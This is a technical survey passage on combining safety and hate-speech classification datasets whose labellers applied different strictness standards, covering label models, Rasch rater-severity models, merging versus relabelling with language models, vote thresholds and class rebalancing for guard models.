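Data programming applies similar models to sources that aren't people. In Snorkel, the Stanford system that made the method popular, a developer writes "labelling functions", which can be keyword rules, existing classifiers or lookups in another dataset. Each function labels an item safe or unsafe, or gives no label. A label model estimates each function's accuracy without access to correct labels, then combines the functions' outputs into a probability for each item. An ordinary classifier trains on the results.

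Agreement rates can reveal accuracy in the simplest version, where each source is equally accurate on safe and unsafe items and errors are independent. Write a vote as +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe, let a_k be twice source k's accuracy minus 1, and let c_12 be the average product of the votes of sources 1 and 2. Then c_12 = a_1·a_2, and with three sources

a_1² = c_12 · c_13 / c_23.

Suppose source 1 agrees with source 2 on 74% of items and with source 3 on 70%, while sources 2 and 3 agree on 65%. The average products are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, so a_1 is 0.8 and source 1 is 90% accurate.

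Differences in strictness violate the independence assumption. If the middle standard is correct, a strict source flags 20% of the safe items, all from the low tier. Every other strict source flags the same items, so once one has flagged a safe item, the chance that another will is 100%, rather than the 20% that independence implies.

If two strict sources and one lenient source label the mixture above, the strict sources agree on every item and each agrees with the lenient one on 75% of items. The formula then estimates accuracy at 100% for the strict sources and 75% for the lenient one. If a second lenient source replaces one of the strict ones, the estimates become 100% for the lenient sources and 75% for the strict one, because the formula treats whichever standard two sources share as correct.

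Even with the correct error rates, the model can overcount votes when it combines them. Under the middle standard, 37.5% of items are unsafe, so the odds that an item is unsafe start at 0.6. A strict source flags every unsafe item and 20% of safe ones, so its flag multiplies those odds by 5. If the other sources abstain, one strict flag raises the probability to 75%. With three strict flags, the model treats them as independent, multiplies the odds by 125 and gets 99%. But the strict sources always flag the same items, so the second and third flags add no information and the correct probability is still 75%.

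A developer can add dependencies between sources to the label model, or group near-identical sources and count each group once. Both methods require knowing which sources are alike. A model that includes each item's severity accounts for the dependence between sources that severity causes, because the votes of consistent sources depend on the item's severity and their own cutoffs.

### A personal threshold on a hidden signal

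Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, modelled annotators of images in this way. Each image has hidden characteristics, which an annotator perceives with some noise, and the annotator says yes if the perceived signal exceeds a personal threshold. For a single characteristic, such as severity, the model amounts to

P(source k flags x) = Φ((s(x) − θ_k) / r_k),

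where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1, and r_k is the amount of noise in source k's judgement. The model recovers three things: where each item lies, where each source draws the line, and how consistently it does so. A higher θ_k means a more lenient source. The full version has several characteristics and lets annotators weight them differently, which accommodates people who disagree about what matters as well as those who disagree about how much is too much.

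*Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) applied a closely related model to judgments of racism. Ten annotators each judged the same 3,000 social media comments about immigration, so every comment was an anchor item. The most lenient annotator flagged 379 comments and the strictest flagged 1,575. All ten agreed that 5.2% of the comments were racist and that 23.8% were not.

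In the model, annotator k flags comment x with probability Φ(λ_k s(x) − γ_k), where s(x) is the comment's severity, λ_k measures how sharply the annotator distinguishes levels of severity, and γ_k is a threshold. The annotator's labelling cutoff is γ_k/λ_k, the severity at which they flag a comment half the time. To fix the scale, the model sets the average severity to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. The annotator with 379 flags has a λ of 1.47 and a γ of 2.03, so their cutoff is 1.38, well above the average severity. The annotator with 1,575 flags has a cutoff of −0.08, just below the average. These estimates imply about 380 and 1,580 flags for the two annotators, very close to the real counts.

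Strictness didn't explain all the disagreement. The model sorted the annotators into a group of six and a group of four, each with its own scale of severity, and the two scales correlated at 0.60. The comments the groups disagreed on tended to contain political language. Strictness also varied within each group, with some annotators' cutoffs near the average comment and others' about one standard deviation or more above it. Describing the disagreement therefore required both separate scales and individual cutoffs.

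The evidence for exactly two scales is limited. The model assigns each annotator to only one scale, so it cannot represent someone who uses both. Cucco and colleagues compare correlated and uncorrelated scales but report no test of two scales against one. The ten annotators also had similar backgrounds.

### Rater severity in Rasch models

Rasch models, which come from educational testing, put items and judges on one scale. The version that Kennedy and colleagues used for hate speech has raters answer ten questions about each comment, such as how insulting it is or whether it calls for violence. With s_n for the hatefulness of comment n, it says that

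log[P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1)] = s_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k.

The left side is the log odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings. δ_i is the difficulty of question i, which is high for genocide and low for disrespect, τ_k is the extra difficulty of reaching rating k from the one below, and α_j is the "severity" of rater j.

For a single yes-or-no question, the formula reduces to the smooth curve used earlier for inconsistent annotators, σ(s_n − α_j), with the rater's severity α_j replacing the labelling cutoff. If a comment has s_n = 0.5 and the question and rating terms are zero, a rater with α_j = −1 says yes 82% of the time, compared with 38% for a rater with α_j = 1.

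The name "severity" is misleading here. Because α_j has a minus sign, a rater with higher severity rates less content as hateful and is therefore more lenient. The term makes sense in exams, where a severe examiner gives low marks, but a low mark for hatefulness is a lenient verdict. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) says that raters with higher severity tend to have a higher threshold for hatefulness, yet its abstract calls the same quantity "labeling strictness". A developer who took that phrase literally and sorted raters by severity would get the order backwards.

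To make it possible to estimate how strict each rater was, Kennedy and colleagues gave each one 20 new comments and six from a shared reference set. The reference set covered six levels of hatefulness, so every rater saw both mild and severe material. Four raters saw each new comment. The overlapping batches and reference comments joined all the raters into one network, in which any two points were at most six links apart, so two raters with no comments in common could be compared through others.

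The estimated reliability of the rater severities was 0.94, where 1 would mean that none of the variation between raters came from estimation error. This figure may be somewhat too high, because a rater who misreads a comment will probably misjudge it on all ten questions, while the model treats the answers as separate evidence.

Unlike the models that give each rater their own noise level, this one assumes all raters are equally consistent, so raters who fit badly have to be removed. Quality checks cut the published corpus from 11,143 annotators and 50,070 comments to 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments. The checks removed people whose answers were too random or too uniform, but also people with extreme severity values, so the remaining data understates how much standards can differ.

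A Rasch model estimates each rater's strictness relative to the others, so it can show that one rater is a full unit more lenient than another, but not which of them follows a particular written policy. To find that out, someone has to label the reference comments under the policy and see where its threshold falls on the scale. Even then, the scale may not clearly separate some levels. The reference comments for hostility and dehumanisation received similar average scores, as did those for violence and genocide, although the researchers had defined them as separate levels.

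### Strictness that depends on the kind of harm

A source may be stricter about some categories of harm than others. A separate cutoff for each category would capture this, but each cutoff needs its own anchors. Spreading 100 anchors over ten categories leaves ten in each. If a source flags half of the anchors, the standard error of its flag rate is 5 percentage points with 100 anchors and 16 with ten.

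Adding a correction to a common severity value needs less data, because most of the estimate still comes from all the items together. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, add a term β_jm to the Rasch formula for rater j and comments about group m:

log[P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1)] = s_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k + β_jm.

The new term has a plus sign, so a higher β_jm means the rater is stricter about that group, whereas a higher α_j means the rater is more lenient overall.

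In another analysis of the same corpus, Sachdeva and colleagues fitted separate models to comments about Black people and comments about white people, and compared each rater's severity in the two. Black raters were stricter about comments targeting Black people, by a median of 0.35, which multiplies the odds of a more hateful rating by 1.42. Among white raters, the median difference was 0.03 in the other direction. Individual raters varied widely in both groups.

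These medians are more reliable than any single rater's result, because the comparison covered 4,276 raters but only 7,333 annotations of comments about white people, fewer than two per rater on average.

Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, estimate thresholds for individual users of a content filter. Their system, PRISM, keeps ten thresholds per user, for dimensions such as insult and violence, and language models score each comment on them. If a user flags a comment that scores below the current threshold t on some dimension, the threshold moves towards the comment's score s:

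new t = (1 − α)t + αs.

The step size α is close to 0.3 for a new user and falls to 0.1 after 100 rated items. If a new user with a threshold of 0.5 flags a comment that scores 0.2, the threshold drops to about 0.41. The threshold rises in a similar way when the user doesn't flag a comment that scores well above it.

PRISM was up to 32% more accurate than filters that ignored the individual user. This shows that the profiles help predict flags, but not that the thresholds are right. A single flag doesn't show which dimension caused it. The update rule lowers every threshold above the comment's score, so a user who flags a violent comment containing no insults will also seem stricter about insults. Comments that are harmful in only one way would make better anchors for estimating the ten thresholds separately.

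### Inferring a policy from labels

The models so far describe a source by a few numbers. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead try to recover the rules behind an annotator's labels in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They compiled 483 concepts relevant to safety, such as ammunition, and used a text-embedding model to mark which ones appear in each item, about ten on average. They then trained a simple model for each annotator to predict the labels from the concepts. One version adds up positive weights, and the other learns rules such as "unsafe if concepts A and B are both present". Items are treated as safe by default.

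The method passed a test with a known answer. The researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and had both label the same data. The features that distinguished the first copy's model were all about drugs, and those that distinguished the second's were all about weapons. The copies' flag rates alone would not have shown which topics they disagreed on.

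Smaller differences are harder to recover. Five language models labelled part of BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and any two of them disagreed on 10 to 20% of items. The version with weights predicted 18 to 27% of their labels wrongly, so a difference between two inferred policies could easily come from the policy models' errors. As a check, the researchers edited unsafe items to remove the concepts that a policy model relied on. The annotators' labels matched the model's prediction for a majority of the edited items, which suggests that many of the concepts influence the labels.

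Concepts are either present or absent, which also makes it hard to express a difference in strictness alone. The question about how burglars choose houses and a plan to break into one share the concept of burglary. A strict annotator might flag any text about burglary, while a lenient one might flag it only if it also contains instructions. If the list has no concept for instructions, the two annotators' policies will look the same or fit the labels badly.

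Inferred policies are most useful for finding disagreements that look like differences in strictness but aren't. Oesterling and colleagues applied the method to DICES, in which 123 people each judged a chatbot's replies in the same 350 conversations. Some people flagged conversations because the user had said something harmful, even when the reply was safe. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

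A rater-severity model would rate all of these people as strict, but the first group had misunderstood the task, and no cutoff on the severity of replies would reproduce their labels. Anchor items that pair a harmful question with a clear refusal would reveal the problem, because an annotator who flags them is probably judging the question rather than the reply.

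## Merging datasets as they are or relabelling them to one standard

A developer whose datasets were labelled to different standards can merge them with their original labels or relabel everything to one standard. Merging is cheaper, and hate-speech researchers have tried it often enough to give some idea of how well the resulting classifiers work. Developers of guard models increasingly relabel, because a language model can label hundreds of thousands of items in a few hours.

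### Merging already involves choosing a cutoff

Before merging datasets, a developer has to give them the same set of labels, which can move a labelling cutoff. AHSD, a dataset of 24,783 tweets, has three labels: hate speech, offensive but not hateful, and neither. If the developer wants only two labels, the offensive tweets have to be grouped with either the hate speech or the tweets labelled neither.

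Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, counted the offensive tweets in AHSD as hate, which makes 83% of the dataset hateful. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) treats every category except hate speech as non-hate, which would make under 6% of AHSD hateful. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, seem to have left the offensive tweets out, since only 5,451 tweets from AHSD remain in their merged data, a quarter of them hateful. All three choices are defensible, but the same annotations become a strict source under the first, a lenient source under the second and a source with no borderline items under the third.

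Smaller decisions can also make the merged data stricter. Where individual annotations were available, Antypas and Camacho-Collados applied a label if two annotators agreed on it, even if those two were not a majority. When identical texts had conflicting labels in different datasets, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, kept the copy marked hateful or offensive. This affected only 75 of about 650,000 examples, but near-copies with conflicting labels are much harder to find.

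### Sixteen datasets in one classifier

Dang and colleagues merged sixteen datasets in English, German, Spanish and Vietnamese. Twelve already had two labels. AHSD and two others distinguished hateful from offensive posts, and the researchers combined those labels into one. In AbusEval, they combined implicit and explicit abuse.

They trained classifiers on all sixteen datasets, on a seven-dataset mixture with no Spanish data, and on the English, German and Spanish datasets separately. The table gives the results for BERT, an early language model that researchers still use widely for classification. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and neutral posts.

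| Test set | Language | Hateful posts | Same-language mixture | Seven datasets | Sixteen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | English | 59% | 77.7 | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| Sexism | English | 13% | 85.1 | 85.9 | 84.5 |
| Covid | English | 20% | 77.5 | 81.1 | 78.1 |
| US_election | English | 13% | 66.5 | 64.2 | 67.5 |
| HateEval-eng | English | 43% | 77.3 | 58.7 | 77.0 |
| AbusEval | English | 21% | 67.0 | 52.1 | 68.6 |
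| AHSD | English | 83% | 91.7 | 49.4 | 91.4 |
| GermEval21 | German | 37% | 59.9 | 56.4 | 59.8 |
| GermEval19 | German | 34% | 74.8 | 73.4 | 77.5 |
| GermEval18 | German | 34% | 76.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| HASOC | German | 25% | 73.5 | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Gahd | German | 43% | 71.0 | 53.2 | 72.9 |
| ViHSD | Vietnamese | 18% | – | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| Haternet | Spanish | 25% | 67.3 | 45.2 | 69.3 |
| HateEval-spa | Spanish | 43% | 75.9 | 36.9 | 78.6 |
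| Chileno | Spanish | 6% | 55.4 | 50.2 | 57.1 |

Merging across languages did little harm. Compared with the classifiers trained on same-language mixtures, the sixteen-dataset classifier lost at most 0.6 points on any test set and gained up to 4.1. But every test set comes from a dataset that was also in the training mixture, so the classifier could score well by recognising dataset-specific cues and following each dataset's own standard. The scores don't show which standard it would apply to a post from outside those datasets.

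The classifier trained on the seven-dataset mixture did much worse on some test sets, but not always because the datasets differed in strictness. It scored 36.9 on HateEval-spa, about what it would get by labelling every post neutral, so it had probably not learned to recognise hate in Spanish.

Strictness is a more likely explanation for AHSD, where most of the positive posts are merely offensive. When the researchers added about 46,000 web texts labelled by a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, BERT's score on AHSD rose from 49.4 to 78.4. The scores on HateEval-eng and AbusEval changed by less than two points, so extra English text can't be the main reason. Qwen labelled 31% of the added English texts as offensive. If the researchers counted those as hate, as they did in the human-labelled data, the additions trained BERT to flag the merely offensive posts that make up most of AHSD's positives.

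Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on the seven datasets raised its score over all sixteen test sets from 67.8 to 76.1 but lowered its score on AHSD from 84.9 to 74.9. Training on the mixture moved the model away from AHSD's standard.

### One source against many at equal size

A merged dataset is usually larger than any of its parts, so a classifier trained on it may do better simply because it has seen more examples. Antypas and Camacho-Collados controlled for this using English tweets from 13 datasets. For each of four language models, they compared training on the single dataset that gave the best average result with training on a mixed sample of the same size. They tested the resulting classifiers on twelve of the datasets and on newly collected tweets about International Women's Day and the International Day Against Homophobia, Transphobia and Biphobia.

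| Model | Training tweets | Twelve test sets, one source | Twelve test sets, mixture | New tweets, one source | New tweets, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 5,290 | 58.3 | 68.6 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| TimeLMs | 1,146 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 59.3 | 70.6 |
| RoBERTa | 1,146 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 53.8 | 78.3 |
| BERT | 2,098 | 57.2 | 61.4 | 50.7 | 60.9 |

The mixture scores higher in every comparison, but much of its lead on the twelve test sets comes from one of them. DEAP, a dataset on prejudice against East Asians, is 97% hateful in the version used here, and the single-source models scored between 9.8 and 19.8 on it. Without DEAP, the mixture's lead shrinks from 10.3 to 7.5 points for BERTweet and from 4.2 to 1.9 for BERT. For TimeLMs and RoBERTa, the single source then leads by 0.3.

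Class balance may explain this. The mixed sample was half hateful, whereas the best single source for TimeLMs and RoBERTa was 24% hateful. A model trained on balanced data flags more tweets as hateful, which helps on a test set where nearly everything is hateful. On the new tweets, the small balanced samples also beat the full merged training set of 58,213 tweets for all four models, so the improvement there did not come from more data. The comparison still suggests that variety helps, but how much is uncertain.

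### Training on each dataset's own labels

Edman and colleagues merged 36 English datasets without converting their labels to a single pair. They turned each example into a question that used the dataset's own category, such as whether a text should be classified as "hateful", and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 61 tasks. They tested the model on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets.

The unified model averaged 70.3, compared with 68.0 for models trained on each dataset separately, and did better on 14 of the 17 tasks. The largest gains came on tasks with finer categories. For example, two datasets about sexism had categories with overlapping definitions, and training on both reduced confusion between them. A difference in cutoff would matter most on the five tasks that involve deciding only whether a text is hateful, offensive or sexist. The unified model did better on three of these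 and worse on two.

To test the model on unfamiliar data, the researchers left each of the nine datasets out of training in turn. The average fell to 56.4, still above the original model's 50.4 without fine-tuning. But fine-tuning made results worse on six tasks, three of which involve deciding whether a text is targeted.

| Task | No fine-tuning | Other datasets only | Own dataset only | All datasets |
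|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval19 B | 33.3 | 29.3 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| HASOC19 C | 63.4 | 44.0 | 52.3 | 52.8 |
| OffensEval20 B | 72.8 | 66.2 | 62.3 | 66.2 |

Edman and colleagues suggest conflicting guidelines as one cause. In HatEval19, a text is labelled as targeted only if it is aimed at an individual, while in HASOC19 the label also covers texts aimed at groups. This fits the HatEval19 result, where examples from the other datasets didn't help but its own did. It explains the other two tasks less well, because even training on their own data alone gave worse results than no fine-tuning. In both datasets more than 80% of the texts are targeted, so class balance may again be part of the reason.

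The researchers considered adding each dataset's guidelines to the prompt, but warn that guidelines with fixed wording would only identify the dataset to the model. They conclude that the benefits of joint training outweigh the conflicts. That holds for average performance on these datasets, which is not the goal of a developer who needs one consistent standard.

### What else changes when datasets are merged

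None of these experiments can isolate the effect of strictness, because adding a dataset also changes the topics, the volume of data, the share of harmful items and often the language. Topics vary a great deal between datasets. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) reports that only eleven of 28 English hate-speech datasets are meant to cover hate speech as a whole, and many of the rest focus on one kind, such as sexism.

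Khurana and colleagues varied the size and class balance of one of their six datasets. Cutting the training set to about the size of the smallest dataset had little effect. Making it 90% non-hateful, which also shrank it, clearly reduced performance on other datasets. *When Does Hate Transfer?* controls both factors by drawing about 4,500 hateful and 4,500 non-hateful posts for each language. But each language has its own datasets and guidelines, so a failure to transfer between languages could still come from a difference in strictness.

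### How relabelling works

Relabelling usually starts with the categories. For GuardZoo, the benchmark of nine merged datasets, Mo and colleagues matched categories that had different names but similar content, such as "violence and physical harm" in one dataset and "violence, aiding and abetting" in another. This gave 19 categories, which they reduced to 15 by merging those that often occurred together.

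Next, three language models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) judged every item. Mo and colleagues accepted the 20,133 items on which all three matched exactly and sent the rest to trained annotators, who had the category definitions and examples from the original datasets.

Because people see only the disputed items, the models limit which standards the process can produce. Suppose each model applies a consistent cutoff on the same severity scale, and people label the disputed items exactly as the policy requires. The models agree on everything milder than the strictest model's cutoff and everything at or above the most lenient model's cutoff. The cutoff in the finished data is therefore

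θ_final = min(max(θ_policy, θ_strictest), θ_most lenient).

If two models start flagging at moderate severity and the third at high, only moderate items reach a person. The question about how burglars choose houses gets a human review, but all three models pass the milder question about burglars and dogs. If the policy forbids low-severity items, that "safe" label is wrong, and nobody will notice. The developer can catch such errors by also having people check a random sample of the items the models agree on. In GuardZoo, people also reviewed items that all three models called unsafe but put in different categories, so fewer unanimous "unsafe" labels went unchecked.

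For DT-Guard, Liu and colleagues used one model, GLM-5.1, and compared its label with the original one.

1. If the two labels matched, they kept the item.
2. If not, GLM-5.1 judged the item three more times.
3. If it gave the same new label every time, an expert checked the change. The researchers kept confirmed changes and deleted the items where the expert rejected the new label.
4. If the three judgements were split, they labelled the item "Borderline".

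This process kept 1,121,574 samples (58% of the original pool). After balancing, the training set had 811,897 samples, of which 44,763 (5.5%) were borderline. The researchers set a target for the borderline share, so the 5.5% doesn't measure how common borderline items are.

The third step favours the model because it removed items whose original label GLM-5.1 firmly disagreed with, even when that label was correct. GLM-5.1 therefore supports all the remaining safe and unsafe labels. The borderline class also has a narrower meaning than the borderline band between sources. It contains items that one model labels inconsistently, whereas comparing strict and lenient models, as the Qwen team did, finds items on which two standards differ. GLM-5.1 might pass the burglary question three times out of three even though a strict source would flag it.

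### Which labels change

Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) report in *Protect* how many labels they changed, which neither Mo and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues do. Their guard model covers toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection (instructions meant to override a model's own). They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to assess public and private data in these categories, and checked samples of its proposed label changes by hand.

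| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 48,218 | 17,004 |
| Safe to unsafe | 341 | 1,353 |
| Unsafe to safe | 9,738 | 2,104 |
| Share of labels Gemini disagreed with | 20.9% | 20.3% |

The researchers allowed text labels to change in either direction but left every unsafe image label as it was. The 2,104 changes of image labels to "safe" must therefore be proposals that they didn't apply.

Nearly all the changes to the text labels made them more lenient. Applying them all would lower the share of text labelled unsafe from about 63% to 44%. Gemini overturned about 32% of the original "unsafe" labels but only 2% of the "safe" ones. Avinash and colleagues attribute this to keyword-based annotation, which would wrongly flag harmless text containing an offensive word. A more lenient cutoff would produce the same one-sided pattern, so the counts can't show how many changes corrected mistakes.

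*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a difference in standards can be mistaken for a labelling error. It describes a system in which two language-model agents argue over whether a chatbot's reply is safe, citing policy documents, and a third gives a verdict. The researchers used the system to audit existing datasets and presented several "safe" labels as wrong. In one example, a chatbot explained how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. The audit changed the label to "unsafe" because a policy from MLCommons, the industry group behind the AILuminate benchmark, forbids presenting misleading information as fact. In another, a chatbot offered to help write a fake news article that would cause panic, and the audit cited a rule against encouraging non-violent crime.

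Both replies may well deserve the new label, but the label is justified by the MLCommons policy, not by the guidelines of the dataset's own annotators. Annotators checking whether replies helped with violence or crime could reasonably have passed the cinnamon remedy. The audit would have to apply the old standard to show that the old label was an error.

The verdicts also depend on which policies the system receives. With the MLCommons policy alone, one version of CourtGuard agreed with 84.0% of the labels in JailJudge, a dataset of jailbreak attempts. Adding OpenAI's usage policies raised agreement to 88.7%. The labels flagged as wrong in an audit would therefore change with the choice of policies. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that an overly broad policy could lead to over-censorship.

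### Whether relabelling helps

None of these projects trained the same model once on the old labels and once on the new labels for the same items, so the benefit of relabelling remains unmeasured. Their reported results either include the effects of other changes or measure how well the model matches the relabeller's own standard.

Gemini relabelled both the training and test items in the Protect data. Protect had 97.5% accuracy on toxic text, against 94.0% for WildGuard, but only Protect had trained on labels from the same source as the test labels. GPT-4.1 reached 97.4% without training on Gemini's labels, so Gemini's standard is at least not unique to it.

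Fine-tuning on GuardZoo raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3Guard model from 76.1% to 89.0% on new items from the same sources. Some of that gain must come from learning GuardZoo's standard. When Mo and colleagues tested the model on two source datasets that they had left out of training, its F1 on unsafe items was 36.9, compared with 91.3 on sources used in training.

Liu and colleagues tested DT-Guard on public benchmarks using the benchmarks' own labels, which avoids this problem. The simplest version, without the intent labels and extra training stages they later added, had an average F1 of 0.851, compared with 0.848 for the Qwen3Guard model of the same size. The two models differ in much more than relabelling, but the comparison gives no sign of a large benefit from it.

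A shared standard can also change which model looks best. On eight benchmarks with various standards, Suleymanov and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 86% for WildGuard and 82% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies a written policy. On a set of attacks that people had labelled under the MLCommons policy, GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored 91.9% and WildGuard 88.5%. The researchers say GPT-OSS-Safeguard's strong result is expected because its instructions follow the same policy. The attacks also differed from the benchmark items, so the policy may not explain the whole reversal.

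### What each approach costs

The choice of relabelling model can matter as much as the choice of dataset. Dang and colleagues had four open models label the same 240,647 web texts as hateful or neutral. Gemma2-9B flagged 6.03% as hateful and Llama3.1-8B only 0.19%, a thirtyfold difference. Each model took four to seven hours on a single graphics card, so the computing costs little compared with human review.

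Human labels can correct for some of these differences. Dang and colleagues trained a small language model on the four models' labels. It scored 56.5 when they combined the labels by simple voting and 63.1 when they used human-labelled data to learn how to weight the four models. The corrected labels follow the standard of the human data, so the developer still needs some examples labelled under the target policy.

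Merging the datasets as they are avoids imposing a relabeller's standard and keeps the intermediate scores that distinguish levels of severity. However, cues about which dataset an example came from can make the classifier's decisions inconsistent. Relabelling to one standard removes the conflict between labels, but it also removes the intermediate scores, and the developer has to relabel the data again if the policy changes.

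Keeping the original labels and the source column reduces the work of relabelling. If a source is stricter than the new standard, its "safe" labels still hold and only its "unsafe" labels need review. If a source is more lenient, only its "safe" labels need review. Suppose half the items in each source of the 40/35/25 mixture are benign and the rest are spread evenly over the other four tiers. To relabel the mixture to the moderate standard, the developer would need to review the unsafe half of the strict source and the safe three quarters of the lenient one, together 39% of the data. About 8% of all labels would change.

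This shortcut requires sources that make few mistakes and apply different cutoffs to the same scale. Protect's text data suggests that it can work approximately, because reviewing only the "unsafe" labels would have found 97% of the changes while skipping more than a third of the items.

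## Training strict and lenient models on purpose

Some developers want both a strict and a lenient classifier from the same data, either to give customers a choice or to find borderline items by comparing the two. They can relabel some items, change how many votes an item needs to count as unsafe, or change the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Any of these can make a classifier flag more or fewer items, but each affects different ones.

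### Changing the labels

*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes two guard models from Nvidia that differ only in how the team treated one label. Annotators could mark a conversation as safe, assign it to one or more categories of harm, or mark it "Needs Caution". The team fine-tuned Llama Guard twice on 11,000 examples, counting "Needs Caution" as unsafe for the "defensive" model and as safe for the "permissive" one.

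The table compares the two models on three test sets. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a model ranks unsafe items above safe ones across all decision cutoffs. F1 depends on which cutoff is used.

| Test set | AUPRC, defensive | AUPRC, permissive | F1, defensive | F1, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| ToxicChat | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
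| Aegis | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The two models rank items about equally well, but their F1 scores differ by up to nine points, and neither is better everywhere. The new labels seem mainly to have changed where the models divide safe items from unsafe ones. Changing the decision cutoff of a single model might have had much the same effect, although two models with equal AUPRC can still rank individual items differently.

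Annotators used "Needs Caution" when they weren't sure whether a text was toxic or when they lacked the context to decide. One example in the guidelines is "Off-course you want to hurt me!", which could be a joke or a plea. The label doesn't mark a middle tier of severity. A casual swear word is much milder than a real threat, but it has its own unsafe category, profanity, so both models are trained to flag it. The two models therefore differ in how they treat unclear items, not in where they set a cutoff on a severity scale. To train models with different severity cutoffs, a developer would have to grade items by severity and relabel a whole tier.

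### Changing the number of votes

If several labellers judge every item, the developer can choose how many must call an item unsafe for it to get that label. Suppose three consistent labellers have cutoffs at low, moderate and high severity. Requiring one vote gives the strictest labeller's standard, requiring two gives the middle one's, and requiring all three gives the most lenient one's. Each item gets a single label, so a classifier trained on these labels should give borderline items scores near 0 or 1 instead of the intermediate scores that a pooled classifier learns.

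In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) compared two such rules for a safety classifier for Singlish, the English creole spoken in Singapore. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 2.0 and PaLM 2 label 138,000 forum comments, then combined the labels by majority (two of three models) or consensus (all three). Consensus was more accurate on 200 difficult comments that the researchers had labelled themselves, so they chose it.

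Foo and Khoo trained their safe-or-unsafe classifier only on comments that all three models had labelled the same way, which left 99,597, or 72% of the total. They dropped the comments with split votes, whereas the lenient standard would have labelled them safe. With the three consistent labellers above, dropping split votes would remove every low and moderate item from the training data. The classifier would learn that cake recipes are safe and break-in plans are unsafe, but it would have no label for the question about how burglars choose houses. Its answer would depend on which of the clear examples the question resembled.

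The choice of labellers matters as much as the number of votes. Foo and Khoo rejected a fourth model, Llama 2, because it called nearly every text unsafe. If they had kept it, a rule requiring two of four votes would in effect have required only one vote from the other three models. The consensus rule would also have been hard to satisfy with human labellers. When 95 crowdworkers labelled 11,997 of the comments, with three people on each, all three agreed only 52.9% of the time.

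Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024) tested the vote threshold more directly in *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, a study of warnings that alert readers to upsetting material such as violence or racism. Three people judged each of 4,135 passages of fan fiction. 46% of the passages needed a warning if one vote was enough, and 23% if two were required. Passages with a single vote often contained only mild or implied harm, so the vote count was a rough guide to severity, although some split votes came from unfamiliar settings or concepts.

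The researchers trained classifiers at both thresholds. When the threshold rose from one vote to two, the share of test passages flagged by the fine-tuned models fell by 3 to 28 percentage points. The test sets also changed, because passages with one vote moved from the positive class to the negative class. Models that used the same prompt at both thresholds, with no training on the passages, were affected only by this change, and they flagged 6 to 10 points more at the higher threshold. The new training labels therefore probably made the fine-tuned models more lenient than the drop suggests.

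Raising the threshold also halved the share of positive examples in the data. That may have had an effect of its own, because a classifier that can't distinguish passages well relies more on how common each label is.

### Changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples

A developer can also keep every label the same and change how often each class appears in training. Suppose 100 training items resemble a particular question, and 60 are labelled "unsafe" and 40 "safe". The classifier should learn a score of 0.60. If the developer includes every safe item twice, there are 60 unsafe and 80 safe items, so the score falls to 60/140, or 0.43.

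In terms of odds, the question went from 60:40 to 60:80, or from 1.5 to 0.75. Doubling the safe examples always halves the odds of "unsafe". If the developer multiplies the safe examples by r, a score of p becomes

p′ = p / (p + r(1 − p)).

This formula lowers every score between 0 and 1 but never changes the order of the scores. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (Guéneau, Celisse and Delange, 2026) proves that rebalancing the classes therefore can't improve a ranking. After the safe examples are doubled, a cutoff of 0.5 flags the same items as a cutoff of 2/3 did before. In theory, the developer could have kept the original model and raised its cutoff to 2/3.

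Applied to the 40/35/25 mixture, the formula gives these scores.

| Severity | Original data | Unsafe examples doubled | Safe examples doubled | Safe examples quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Moderate | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| High or extreme | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard at a cutoff of 0.5 | moderate | strict | moderate | lenient |

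If the developer instead relabels the borderline band, marking every low and moderate item as safe, the scores for those items drop to 0 and no other scores change. Changing the ratio moves every uncertain score, whatever the reason for the uncertainty. For example, the comment "Shoot that dirtbag horse!" might score 0.60 because it is unclear whether it refers to a video game. Doubling the safe examples would lower that score as well as the score of a moderately harmful question.

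Changing the ratio also has no effect if the labels are perfectly consistent. A classifier trained on one such strict source should give the burglary question a score of 1, which the formula leaves unchanged for any r, whereas relabelling would change it.

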